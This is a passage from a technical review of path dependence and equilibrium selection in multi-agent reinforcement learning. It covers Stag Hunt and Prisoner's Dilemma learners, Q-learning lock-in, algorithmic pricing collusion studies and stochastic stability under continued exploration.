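For these three versions, Yasir and colleagues then trained agents for 500 iterations with rewards only for hunting. They restored the reward for plants and trained the agents for another 500 iterations. The agents kept hunting and earned far more reward than those trained from scratch. Since the final game and the algorithm were the same in both cases, the difference came from the starting policies. This is the clearest evidence of path dependence among these studies, although the second stage was only half as long as the original training, and the agents might have slowly drifted back to plants if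 it had continued.

The two kinds of agent earned the following average payoffs when they played against each other. Hunting is worthwhile if the partner's probability of hunting is above the value in the last column, which is calculated from the other columns.

| Start positions | Two hunters | Hunter with forager | Forager with hunter | Two foragers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
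| Agents random, stag fixed | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.14 |
| All random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.19 |

Hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium here, and it is also risk-dominant by the standard definition because all three thresholds are below one half. Yasir and colleagues, however, describe foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium.

The simple gradient model of the previous section also wrongly predicts that agents will usually learn to hunt. For a threshold t below one half, the share of uniformly random starts that lead to hunting is 1 − 2t², or about 93% even in the least favourable version. The model treats each agent as a mixture of a skilled hunter and a skilled forager, but an untrained network rarely catches a randomly moving stag with its partner, so it has little experience of the large reward.

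Another result supports this explanation. Yasir and colleagues trained a single PPO controller to run both agents and maximise their combined reward. It did about as badly in the same three versions, even though it didn't depend on a separate partner. The difficulty of discovering the joint hunt seems to matter at least as much as the risk of hunting alone.

The averages are more informative about individual pairs in some versions than in others. A pair earns 4 if both agents forage and 50 if both hunt successfully. In the three foraging versions, the mean over five runs rarely exceeded 4. A single pair that always hunted would have raised it to about 13, so no pair did. In the other five versions, the means lay between 4 and 50. Yasir and colleagues interpret these means as agents mixing the two strategies, but a mean of 41, for example, could also come from four pairs that always hunt and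 one that always forages.

### Conventions among 24 learners

Larger groups can have many more equilibria. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) trained 24 agents, each with its own network, in a world of 685 berry plants in five colours. Berries ripen faster when more plants have the same colour, and agents can spend time replanting unripe ones in another colour. In the standard set-up, an agent receives a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. All agents therefore benefit from settling on one colour, but those with different favourites benefit most from different colours.

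Köster and colleagues count at least eleven stable states. In one, no colour dominates. In five, one colour makes up about 58% of the plants, at which point agents stop replanting and leave the work to others. In the remaining five, all the plants are one colour.

When every episode began with only yellow plants, the agents kept the plants yellow, even when every agent preferred red. When episodes began with an equal mix, the agents never reached a single colour, even when they all preferred the same one. This difference is not evidence of path dependence, because the initial plants are part of the game, which resets to them in every episode, and the agents' networks started out random in both cases.

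Chance seems to affect whether any convention forms. Köster and colleagues varied how many agents preferred yellow and plotted each run separately. Either one colour spread widely and the harvest was large, or no colour did and the harvest stayed small. A large group of agents that preferred yellow was necessary for success but didn't guarantee it. Averaging the runs would give a medium harvest typical of neither outcome. Only seven runs reached the large harvest, and the number of agents that preferred yellow varied among them, so there are too few to estimate the probability of success for any one number.

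It is easier to predict which colour wins. In one long experiment, 11 agents preferred red and the other 13 were split among three other colours. Each group first planted its own colour, but the blue group and later the yellow group switched to planting red. Other seeds gave similar results. When the four groups were equally large, the brightest colour won.

Agents with no favourite colour would provide a cleaner test of whether chance decides which colour dominates. Köster and colleagues trained such agents and found that they converged on fewer colours. However, the reported average is of entropy, which measures how mixed the colours are and is the same whichever one dominates. It therefore can't show whether different colours dominated in runs with different seeds.

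In long runs, groups occasionally moved from one convention to another, but agents could not switch quickly. In a further experiment, Köster and colleagues redrew the 24 players for each episode from a pool of twelve networks, which changed how many players preferred each colour. The agents did not learn to choose a convention that suited the players present.

### Fixed and changing partners

In these experiments, the same agents usually trained together throughout. *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games* (Merrill and McAvoy, 2025) compared fixed pairs with pairs reshuffled after every update. The 50 agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the five-entry strategies described in the first section, and each followed the gradient of its own return.

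On average over ten seeds, fixed pairs quickly learned to defect. Reshuffled agents also moved towards defection at first, but then learned to cooperate. Merrill and McAvoy found the same advantage for reshuffling in three other social dilemmas, and when agents had to estimate their gradients from play.

They attribute the recovery to forgiving strategies, which often cooperate even after the partner has defected. After 20,000 rounds of learning, strategies that exploit cooperators dominated the population. Meeting forgiving partners then gradually shifted the exploiters towards cooperation, and by 100,000 rounds most agents had become more cooperative. A fixed pair has no such outside influence once both agents defect. Stopping early would have reversed the conclusion, as with the harvest in Perolat and colleagues' experiment.

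Reshuffling changes the training set-up, so its effect is not path dependence. But the starting strategies also matter. Merrill and McAvoy ran 25 trials for each population size from 2 to 50. Small populations mostly ended in defection, while those of about ten or more began to reach cooperation consistently. A larger population is more likely to include the forgiving strategies that allow a recovery.

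With neural-network strategies, populations of 50 reliably learned to cooperate if many of their initial probabilities of cooperating were close to 0 or 1. When these probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, populations frequently failed to sustain cooperation. Some succeeded under identical settings, so the outcome depended on the strategies drawn at the start or on the random pairings. For strategies stored as tables, however, the most extreme starts that Merrill and McAvoy tried gave the worst results, because agents that are almost certain to cooperate or defect change very slowly.

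The averages for fixed pairs may also combine different outcomes. In one game, repeated mutual defection damages the environment and leaves each agent with −5. Fixed pairs averaged slightly above −1, and Merrill and McAvoy describe them as cooperating about two-thirds of the time. But 50 agents in fixed pairs amount to 25 separate experiments per seed, or 250 over ten seeds, so the same average could arise if most pairs always cooperated and the rest mostly defected.

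## Lock-in among Q-learning agents in repeated games and markets

Merrill and McAvoy's agents adjusted their probabilities of cooperating by following a gradient. A Q-learner instead chooses actions using a table of value estimates, so its starting point includes those estimates. Two pairs of Q-learners can behave identically at first and still reach different outcomes because their initial estimates differ.

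As in the earlier Stag Hunt example, a Q-learner that underestimates an action can discover the mistake only by exploring. In many experiments, exploration fades over time, and the learners can then become locked in, meaning that they never leave their current state, even if one of them would earn more by doing so.

### Optimistic estimates and a shared table

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that Q-learners can escape permanent defection by learning win-stay-lose-shift. The two players are copies of a single agent that share one Q-table and remember only the previous round. In this setting, always defect, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift can each be a stable end point of learning, but tit-for-tat cannot.

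Win-stay-lose-shift can be an end point only if it is a best response to itself. The first section showed that it is not under the original Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, so the following example raises the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.5 and uses a discount factor γ of 0.8.

Suppose both players have just defected, never explore, and have a learning rate of 0.1. Q(DD, C) is the estimated value of cooperating after both defected, and the other entries use the same notation. The table starts with Q(DD, C) = 8, Q(DD, D) = 9, Q(CC, C) = 12 and Q(CC, D) = 13, and defection also has the higher estimate after rounds in which only one player defected. Both players therefore start with a policy of always defecting.

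1. Both players defect and earn 1 per round. Q(DD, D) falls towards 5, which is what earning 1 forever is worth. After 15 rounds it drops below 8, so the players now cooperate after mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy lose-shift.
2. The players still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. Each joint defection lowers Q(CC, D). After six more rounds it is 11.7, which is below Q(CC, C).
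3. The players now cooperate after mutual cooperation as well, which makes their strategy win-stay-lose-shift. They cooperate in every later round, and Q(CC, C) rises towards 17.5, the value of earning 3.5 forever.

In general, if the players start by always defecting and never explore, this sequence is guaranteed when

P/(1 − γ) < Q(DD, C) < (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) < Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ)

and Q(DD, D) is below Q(CC, C), where R and P are again the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The three bounds are the values of permanent defection, of alternating between defection and cooperation, and of permanent cooperation. Here they are 5, 10.6 and 17.5. Q(DD, C) has to be optimistic in the sense that it exceeds what the players actually earn by defecting.

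Small changes to the initial Q-table change the outcome. If Q(DD, C) starts at 4 instead of 8, Q(DD, D) never falls below it and the players defect forever. If Q(CC, C) starts at 9.5 instead of 12, the players reach lose-shift and then alternate between cooperation and defection forever. All three pairs of players start with the same policy, but the original pair ends up cooperating in every round, the second in none and the third in half.

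Bertrand and colleagues extended the result to players that explore. If the exploration and learning rates are small enough, the players reach win-stay-lose-shift or lose-shift with probability as close to 1 as desired. The theorem counts lose-shift as cooperative, although its players cooperate only every other round. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, cooperation was more common at lower exploration and learning rates, and it disappeared when the players explored 20% of the time. The same path appeared with neural networks. After practice against a random player, a deep Q-network playing against itself moved from always defecting to win-stay-lose-shift in about 6,000 iterations.

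The shared table removes much of the dilemma, however. Unless one explores, the two copies always make the same move, so neither earns 5 by exploiting the other or 0 by being exploited. In effect, a single agent is choosing between 3.5 and 1. Independent learners with separate tables can make different moves even when neither explores, and the proof does not cover them. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which such learners kept switching strategies but played win-stay-lose-shift most of the time.

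### Never learning that undercutting pays

In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) give each agent its own Q-table. The agents are firms that choose prices from a finite list in each period, knowing what every firm charged in the previous period. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. Every firm would earn more if they all charged some higher price, but a firm can usually gain in the short run by undercutting the others.

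During an initial phase the firms explore by the softmax rule, which chooses each price with a probability proportional to e^(Q/β). A higher temperature β makes the choice more random. After this phase each firm always charges the price with the highest estimate. Chica and colleagues proved that all firms will charge a given price p forever if two conditions hold for each of them when exploration ends:

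- p has the highest estimate, both in the current state and in the state where every firm has just charged p;
- in the latter state, no other price has an estimate above π/(1 − γ), where π is the firm's profit per period when everyone charges p.

The first condition makes every firm charge p in the next period, and the second keeps them charging it. Undercutting may still be profitable, because the conditions concern only the firms' estimates, and the firms never revise their estimates for undercutting after exploration ends.

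Firms can meet these conditions even if every estimate starts at zero. Chica and colleagues calculate the probability of one route, in which all the firms happen to charge p in every exploration period. With a constant learning rate α and temperature β, and the same profit π for every firm, the probability of lock-in at p is at least the product, over all firms and exploration periods t, of

1 / (1 + m e^(−yₜ/β)),

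where m is the number of other prices. The term yₜ is zero in the first period and π/(1 − γ) × [1 − (1 − α(1 − γ))^(t−2)] from the second period on. It tracks how the estimate for p grows each time the firms charge it.

In this example, two firms each choose a High or Low price and receive the original Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, with High as cooperation and Low as defection. The parameters are γ = 0.8, α = 0.5 and β = 1. The firms explore for four periods, and they charged different prices in the period just before exploration began.

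| Period | Estimate for High if both always chose it | Chance that both choose High | Estimate for Low if both always chose it | Chance that both choose Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 67% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 4 | 2.85 | 89% | 0.95 | 52% |
| All four | | 3.7% | | 1.3% |

If both firms choose High four times before exploration ends, each firm's estimate for High after mutual High prices is about 4.1, while its estimate for Low is still 0. Both firms then charge High forever, although a firm that switched to Low would earn 5 instead of 3 in that period. Trying Low in period 3 could have prevented this, because it would have raised a firm's estimate for Low to at least 2.5, above its estimate of 1.5 for High.

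The last column shows why the same argument applies to the competitive price. The proof requires only that the firms earn a positive profit at the price they repeat. Both outcomes therefore have positive probability from the same all-zero table, and chance during exploration determines which one occurs. A firm locked in at Low has less to discover, because it would earn nothing by charging High alone. The argument fails at the competitive price if the profit there is zero, because repeating that price leaves every estimate tied at zero.

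The percentages are lower bounds that count only one path to lock-in, so they do not show how often lock-in happens or which price is more likely. With two firms and two prices, the bound cannot exceed 1/16, because each firm chooses between the prices with equal probability in each of the first two periods.

A random initial Q-table can also decide the outcome, because the price it ranks highest stays highest if exploration is too brief to overturn the ranking. Chica and colleagues prove that this too has positive probability, though the lower bound they prove is below 1/256 for two firms and two prices. They also show that the outcome can be settled before exploration ends, once one price's lead is too large for the remaining updates to reverse.

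### The founding pricing experiment

Simulations give a better idea of how often high prices emerge. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that started most of this research, in which two Q-learning firms sold similar but not identical products. Each firm chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit. The firms remembered the previous period's prices and had a discount factor of 0.95. Their initial estimate of each price's value was its value against a rival that chose prices at random.

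The exploration rate in period t was e^(−bt), so the firms chose at random at first and hardly explored by the end. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of b and 100 learning rates, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. A session ended when neither firm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached this point, and at the middle settings they took about 850,000 periods on average.

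They measured the profit gain, which is 0% if the firms earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. It averaged between 70% and 90% across the whole grid of settings. The results below are for one combination of settings, with a learning rate of 0.15 and enough exploration for a firm to try each price in each state about 20 times by chance alone.

| Final prices | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Sessions in which both firms played a best response |
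|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and equal | 27.7% | 86.6% | 68.6% |
| Constant but unequal | 36.6% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| Cycle of two periods | 23.8% | 84.6% | 29.4% |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 79.3% | 2.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | 84.9% | 50.5% |

Every session had the same firms, settings and initial table, so the different price patterns must come from the random initial prices and from chance during exploration. This path dependence affects price patterns much more than profits. The profit gain had a standard deviation of only 11 percentage points. One could have predicted high profits in a new session with some confidence, but not whether the two firms would charge the same price.

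The firms priced almost competitively when they had no reason to do otherwise. They made only modest gains when they had no memory and so could not respond to each other's last price. When the discount factor was 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, and rounding to the nearest available price could explain about 12 percentage points of that. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the high prices in the main experiment depended on learned strategies. After a price cut, the firms punished each other with low prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to high ones.

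### Genuine and spurious collusion

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues call this genuine collusion, and call collusion spurious when prices are high only because the algorithms have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Chica and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in from the all-zero table is spurious by this definition.

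Spurious collusion should disappear when a firm experiments more or adopts a better algorithm, whereas a firm facing genuine collusion would lose money by undercutting.

According to Chica and colleagues, Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) report that later work by Abada and others found no collusion among Q-learners that explored enough. Research by Asker and colleagues also supports the view that prices stay high because the algorithms know too little about the alternatives. Their algorithms sustained high prices when they learned only from the prices they charged, but priced competitively when they also calculated what every other price would have earned.

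The 2020 experiment also contains evidence against the idea that high prices depend on ignorance. In about half of the sessions in the table, neither firm could have gained by changing its strategy, and the average profit gain in those sessions was 85.4%, slightly above the overall average. In the rest, the loss from not playing a best response was typically a fraction of a percent. The initial estimates can't explain much either, because after 20 random trials an initial value contributes only about 3% of the final estimate. More exploration also made best responses more common, which is the opposite of what one would expect if ignorance kept prices high.

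Heavy exploration can disrupt a working system of punishment, because one firm's experiments make the market less predictable for the other. So the disappearance of high prices under heavy exploration does not prove that they were a mistake, either. Bertrand and colleagues found something similar in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where win-stay-lose-shift stops being an equilibrium when the players explore too much.

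Banchio and Mantegazza (2023) describe another route to high prices, which they call spontaneous coupling. As Chica and colleagues summarise it, learners that rarely explore make correlated errors in their estimates, which lead them back to high prices together. A small example shows how this can happen without any memory of the other player's moves. Two Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.1 play the original Prisoner's Dilemma and ignore future rewards. Both start with estimated values of 3 for cooperation and 2.9 for defection, and player 1 explores once, in round 1.

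| Round | Moves (player 1, player 2) | Player 1's new estimates (C, D) | Player 2's new estimates (C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | 3.00, 3.11 | 2.70, 2.90 |
| 2 | D, D | 3.00, 2.90 | 2.70, 2.71 |
| 3 | C, D | 2.70, 2.90 | 2.70, 2.94 |
| 4 | D, D | 2.70, 2.71 | 2.70, 2.75 |
| 5 | D, D | 2.70, 2.54 | 2.70, 2.57 |
| 6 | C, C | 2.73, 2.54 | 2.73, 2.57 |

The players then cooperate until one of them explores again. Each has learned about defection mostly while the other was defecting too, so both underestimate what defecting would earn against a cooperator. Rounds 2 to 6 look like a punishment followed by forgiveness, although neither player has a strategy that reacts to the other. An experimenter can distinguish this pattern from actual punishment by switching off learning before forcing a deviation. These players would then keep choosing the same action whatever the other did.

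The averaged version of memoryless Q-learning that Banchio and Mantegazza analysed has no stable point where cooperation has a higher estimated value than defection. But for some exploration rates and payoffs, the learners can settle where the two estimates are equal, and there they cooperate part of the time. Bertrand and colleagues describe this partial cooperation as an artefact of having no memory.

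Simulations of memoryless firms differ on how much this matters. Calvano and colleagues found only modest profit gains, whereas Bichler and colleagues cite work by Lambin (2024) in which collusion arose. Calvano and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which firms with neither memory nor foresight restricted their output even more than firms with both. Since firms without memory or foresight can't punish each other, that result must be a failure to optimise. We therefore can't tell from high prices alone which kind of collusion has occurred.

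Researchers also dispute whether competing firms would choose algorithms that behave this way. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, treat the choice of settings as a game of its own. They simulated every pairing of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, and scored each firm by its average profit over 40,000 periods. When each firm's settings were a best response to the other's, prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Much higher prices required the firms to choose their settings jointly.

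This is evidence about which learning rules firms would adopt, and it depends on which profits are counted. Carissimo and colleagues count profits earned during learning and keep the exploration rate constant, a case the next section examines. Calvano and colleagues measure profits only after learning has finished, so their results leave out any profits the firms lose during the long period of exploration.

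### Gradient learners and faster collusion

Learners that adjust a policy directly can also, in theory, reach several outcomes. Chica and colleagues summarise two results by Possnig. In the first (2023), actor-critic learners play a repeated game where firms choose how much to produce. The policies they can settle on correspond to the stable points of a differential equation. If the learners observe more than the last period's price, they reach a collusive equilibrium with positive probability. The second (2024) covers a broad class of learning rules, including Q-learning, and relates the outcomes they can reach in repeated games to the folk theorem.

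One practical objection to the pricing experiments is that Q-learning is too slow. If firms changed prices every hour, 850,000 periods of learning would take 97 years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a faster algorithm, soft actor-critic, in the same market with two firms. Soft actor-critic uses neural networks, so each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, and it learns where to explore more. Its estimate for undercutting is therefore less likely to stay unchanged than one in a Q-learning table.

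Frick ran 100 seeds for 50,000 periods each, or nearly six years of hourly prices. Frick compares this with German petrol stations, where Assad and colleagues found that margins rose over a couple of years after competing stations adopted pricing software.

Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. The final profit gain averaged about 30%, much less than in the Q-learning experiment. It ranged from 10% to 60%, so the seed mattered more than in that experiment. Two firms that chose prices at random would have a profit gain of about 40%.

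To separate genuine from spurious collusion, Frick switched off learning and forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period. Undercutting was unprofitable in 36% of the tests, and in those cases the rival cut its price before both firms gradually returned to their earlier prices. The percentage counts each firm separately, so the share of pairs in which neither firm could gain is at most 36%. Unprofitable undercutting is also weak evidence of collusion by itself, because it already occurred in 41% of tests after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. The evidence for genuine collusion is high prices together with effective punishment, which only some runs achieved.

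In most of the other tests, undercutting was profitable, but the typical gain was tiny. Reaching high profits quickly does not by itself indicate genuine collusion. Frick also tried PPO, the algorithm used in several of the social dilemma experiments, which achieved profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods. But its high prices were unconditional, so a rival could have undercut them without being punished.

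Even after learning has stopped, the outcome can depend on the starting prices. For one run, Frick mapped how the two trained firms would respond to every possible pair of previous prices. Their policies had two stable points, one near the competitive price and one far above it. After a small price cut the firms returned to the high price, but after a large one they settled at the low price. Other runs had one or two stable points.

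## Long-run selection when agents never stop exploring

The lock-in described in the previous section requires exploration to fade. If agents keep exploring at a constant rate, an unlucky run of random actions can push them from one equilibrium to another, so no state has to be permanent. Given enough time, they may visit every equilibrium repeatedly. The starting point then stops mattering, and the game and the learning rule determine how much time the agents spend at each equilibrium.

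This forgetting depends on chance events. The smooth Q-learning equation discussed earlier replaces random play with its average, so it leaves out the rare runs of bad luck that move real learners from one outcome to the other.

### Counting mistakes

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) showed how rare mistakes can select an equilibrium. Both consider groups whose members usually choose a best reply to what others have done, but occasionally make a mistake. Because mistakes can move the group from any state to any other, the long-run share of time it spends in each state does not depend on where it starts. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share does not also approach zero as the probability of a mistake approaches zero. Young found that typically only one equilibrium in a coordination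 game is stochastically stable.

Suppose ten hunters play the Stag Hunt from the first section, each against all nine others. In every period, each hunter chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous period, but with probability ε does the opposite. Stag is the better choice if more than three quarters of the others hunt it, which here means at least seven of the nine.

If all ten are hunting the stag and two switch to hares by mistake, everyone still sees at least seven others hunting the stag, so the group returns to it. If three switch, the seven remaining stag hunters each see only six others and switch to hares. The three who made the mistake see seven and return to the stag, but they are now the only ones hunting it, so they switch to hares one period later. Three simultaneous mistakes are therefore enough to destroy the stag equilibrium.

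Leaving the hare equilibrium takes eight simultaneous mistakes. With seven, each new stag hunter sees only six others and goes back to hunting hares.

For small ε, the chance of leaving Stag in a given period is about 120ε³ and the chance of leaving Hare is about 45ε⁸, where 120 and 45 are the numbers of ways to pick three and eight hunters out of ten. The ratio of time spent at Stag to time spent at Hare is therefore about 0.4ε⁵. This ratio approaches zero as ε does, so only Hare is stochastically stable.

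Hare prevails in the long run because it is risk-dominant. In a large group, about a quarter of the hunters must err to move the group from Stag to Hare, while about three quarters must err to move it back. The group would favour Stag only if two stag hunters earned more than 6 each instead of 4. Mailath and colleagues proved that the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in symmetric two-action games with two equilibria of this kind. Garrido-Merchán lists this tendency of noisy independent learning among the points on which game theory and single-agent reinforcement learning differ.

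With more than two equilibria, the agents may move between two of them through a third, so counting direct moves is not enough. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method, which goes back to Young. If the probability of a move shrinks in proportion to εʳ, the move's resistance is r. For each state, the method then finds the set of moves with the lowest total resistance that leads there from every other state. The states with the lowest totals are stochastically stable. In the hunters' case, the totals are 3 for Hare and 8 for Stag.

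### When satisfied agents explore less

The count assumes that agents make mistakes equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that if mistakes represent experiments, agents should experiment less when they are doing well.

Suppose the hunters err with probability ε when the group is heading for Hare, but only εᵃ when it is heading for Stag. Leaving Stag now has a resistance of 3a, so Stag becomes the stochastically stable equilibrium when a exceeds 8/3. With a = 3, the group spends about 75% of its time hunting the stag when ε = 0.1, and about 97% when ε = 0.01.

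Bergin and Lipman proved, much more generally, that one can approximate any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, including any division of time between equilibria, by choosing suitable small mistake rates for the different states. The rates must shrink at different speeds. If hunters at the stag equilibrium made only half as many mistakes as the others, Hare would still be selected in the limit. We can therefore use stochastic stability to predict an outcome only if we know how exploration varies with the agents' situation.

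### Constant exploration in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

An ε-greedy Q-learner with a constant ε explores equally often in every state, but its policy changes more easily in some states than in others. Its preferred action changes only when its estimates for two actions swap order, which happens more easily when the estimates are close. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) use this idea in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* to predict when two learners will spend most of their time cooperating.

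Their learners play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with separate Q-tables, remember one round, and keep both the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε constant. Each learner has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 strategy pairs. Depending on the payoffs and the discount factor, up to three of these pairs are equilibria: both always defect, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay-lose-shift.

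Exploration affects these three very differently. The following shares are for players who keep the same strategy but choose at random 10% of the time, so each makes the wrong move in 5% of rounds.

| Strategy of both players | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.3% | 9.5% | 90.3% |
| Grim trigger | 2.5% | 9.5% | 88.0% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 81.7% | 9.5% | 8.8% |

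Once grim-trigger players start defecting, they return to cooperation only when both cooperate by mistake in the same round. Of the three equilibria, only win-stay-lose-shift keeps most of the gains from cooperation when players make mistakes.

Meylahn and Schäfer therefore compare the stability of win-stay-lose-shift with that of always defecting. For each equilibrium, they calculate the gap between the values of the better and the worse action in each of the four states, and take the smallest gap as the barrier that random fluctuations must overcome. With T and S again standing for the payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator, the comparison is simple when exploration is very rare:

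- A player who cooperates by mistake against a defector loses P − S.
- A player who defects by mistake under win-stay-lose-shift gains T − R at once and loses R − P in the next round, so the net loss is γ(R − P) − (T − R).

Cooperation is more stable if the second loss is larger. Allowing for exploration, the condition becomes

γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]).

The table gives the discount factor that this condition requires, next to the one needed for win-stay-lose-shift to be an equilibrium at all.

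| T, R, P, S | Equilibrium without exploration | More stable than defection, ε near 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 1, 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85 | None |
| 5, 3.5, 1, 0 | 0.60 | None | None | None |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | None | None | None | None |

With the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no discount factor is high enough. The same is true if mutual cooperation pays 3.5, although the players with a shared Q-table in the previous section learned win-stay-lose-shift with those payoffs. Defection is the more stable equilibrium, so independent learners that never stop exploring should spend most of their time defecting.

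Meylahn and Schäfer tested the condition on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. For each combination, they ran ten simulations of 200 million periods and measured occupation times, the fraction of a run spent in each pair of strategies. They used the condition to predict whether cooperative or defecting pairs would dominate, and scored the predictions with the macro F1 score, which weights both outcomes equally. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The condition scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and shifting the threshold in either direction lowered the score.

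That is a strong result for a formula that ignores the learning rate and the size of the fluctuations, but the score depends on what counts as cooperation. It was about 0.95 for predicting whether mutual defection would occur in more than half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for predicting whether mutual cooperation would. Close to the threshold and above it, one player often defected while the other cooperated, with the two taking each role about equally often, so a fall in mutual defection did not always make mutual cooperation the main outcome.

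The results are also relevant to the dispute over whether pricing algorithms keep prices high only because they stop exploring too soon. In these simulations exploration never fades, yet cooperation can still dominate. The harm to customers would then depend on the share of time that prices are high. Meylahn and Schäfer do not call this collusion, because that would also require showing that competing firms would choose such algorithms.

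### Testing whether the start has been forgotten

Long-run shares are informative only if the runs are long enough for the starting point to stop mattering. Meylahn and Schäfer checked this by starting the same learners from ten different Q-tables:

- one with every estimate at the highest possible payoff, and one with every estimate at the lowest;
- three with the correct values for each of the three equilibria;
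- five filled at random.

After 200 million periods, they compared the occupation times of five common strategy pairs across different starting points. If the times differed by less than 0.05 between all starting points for every pair, they treated the starting point as having no lasting effect.

This test is more demanding than the usual comparison of random seeds because some runs start at each known equilibrium. Ten randomly started runs could reach the same equilibrium because they all began in its basin of attraction. A run that starts at a different equilibrium and stays there would show that the outcome depends on the starting point.

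Runs from different starting points gave matching results when learning and exploration were both fast, but not when both were slow. The exploration rate needed for a match was roughly proportional to γ/α, so slower learners had to explore more. At intermediate rates, some runs switched between equilibria so rarely that their occupation times could appear settled by chance. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore used only learning and exploration rates of 0.1 or more in their main simulations. They ran the test at one set of payoffs for each combination of learning settings, which leaves some uncertainty about the other payoffs. The prediction was also less accurate at high discount factors, where forgetting was slowest.

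Meylahn and Schäfer also proved part of the claim. If the learning rate is low enough, then from any start the learners keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each strategy is a best response to some fixed opponent. This happens because a player exploring at random can, by luck, play like any fixed opponent for long enough that the other player learns the best response. The proof does not show that occupation times settle on the same values from every start, which they leave as a conjecture. It also requires very slow learning. At the discount factors in their main simulations, their formula puts the limit on the learning rate below 0.0004, hundreds of times lower than the rates they simulated. For those rates, the evidence is the agreement between the ten starts.

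Continued exploration doesn't guarantee forgetting under every learning rule. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) study agents that explore at a constant rate but update their policies only after collecting a large batch of experience. A large batch averages out the random actions, so a few unlucky moves don't change anyone's policy. Martucci and colleagues proved that with large enough batches these agents converge to an equilibrium in a broad class of games, including games with several equilibria.

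Path dependence then returns, and the speed of updating affects it. In a simplified repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where grim trigger and always defecting are both equilibria, Martucci and colleagues varied how far each update moves the agents' estimates towards the newly learned values. Smaller steps enlarged the basin of the equilibrium with the more favourable value gaps, which was sometimes cooperation and sometimes defection. They also cite work by Barfuss and Meylahn in which noise from small batches roughly doubled the frequency of cooperation. To predict whether the effect of the starting point will fade, one therefore needs to know both the exploration rate and how much of the randomness in play reaches the policy updates.

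### Rules designed to select an equilibrium

Bergin and Lipman's result can also be read as an opportunity, because a designer who controls how agents explore can influence where they end up. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, constructed such a rule for one-shot games. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, extended it to Markov games. Each player holds a belief about the others' policies, and learning proceeds in epochs:

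1. The players keep their policies fixed and record what they observe.
2. At the end of the epoch, each player may run a statistical test of whether its belief fits the observations.
3. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but with probability ξ^f(V) draws a new one anyway.
4. Each player adopts a policy that is close to a best response to its belief.

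Here V is the payoff the player expects, f is an increasing function, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. Players who expect a higher payoff therefore explore less. In the Stag Hunt with ξ = 0.1 and f(V) = V, a player explores with probability 0.001 at the hare equilibrium and 0.0001 at the stag equilibrium.

When one player draws a new belief and changes policy, the others' beliefs can fail their tests, and everyone may then start over. A single exploring player can therefore upset any equilibrium, so the counts of three and eight mistakes in the earlier example no longer matter. The player with the lowest transformed payoff f(V) explores most and is therefore the most likely to upset an equilibrium. Wang and Wu proved that the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate equilibria that maximize this lowest transformed payoff.

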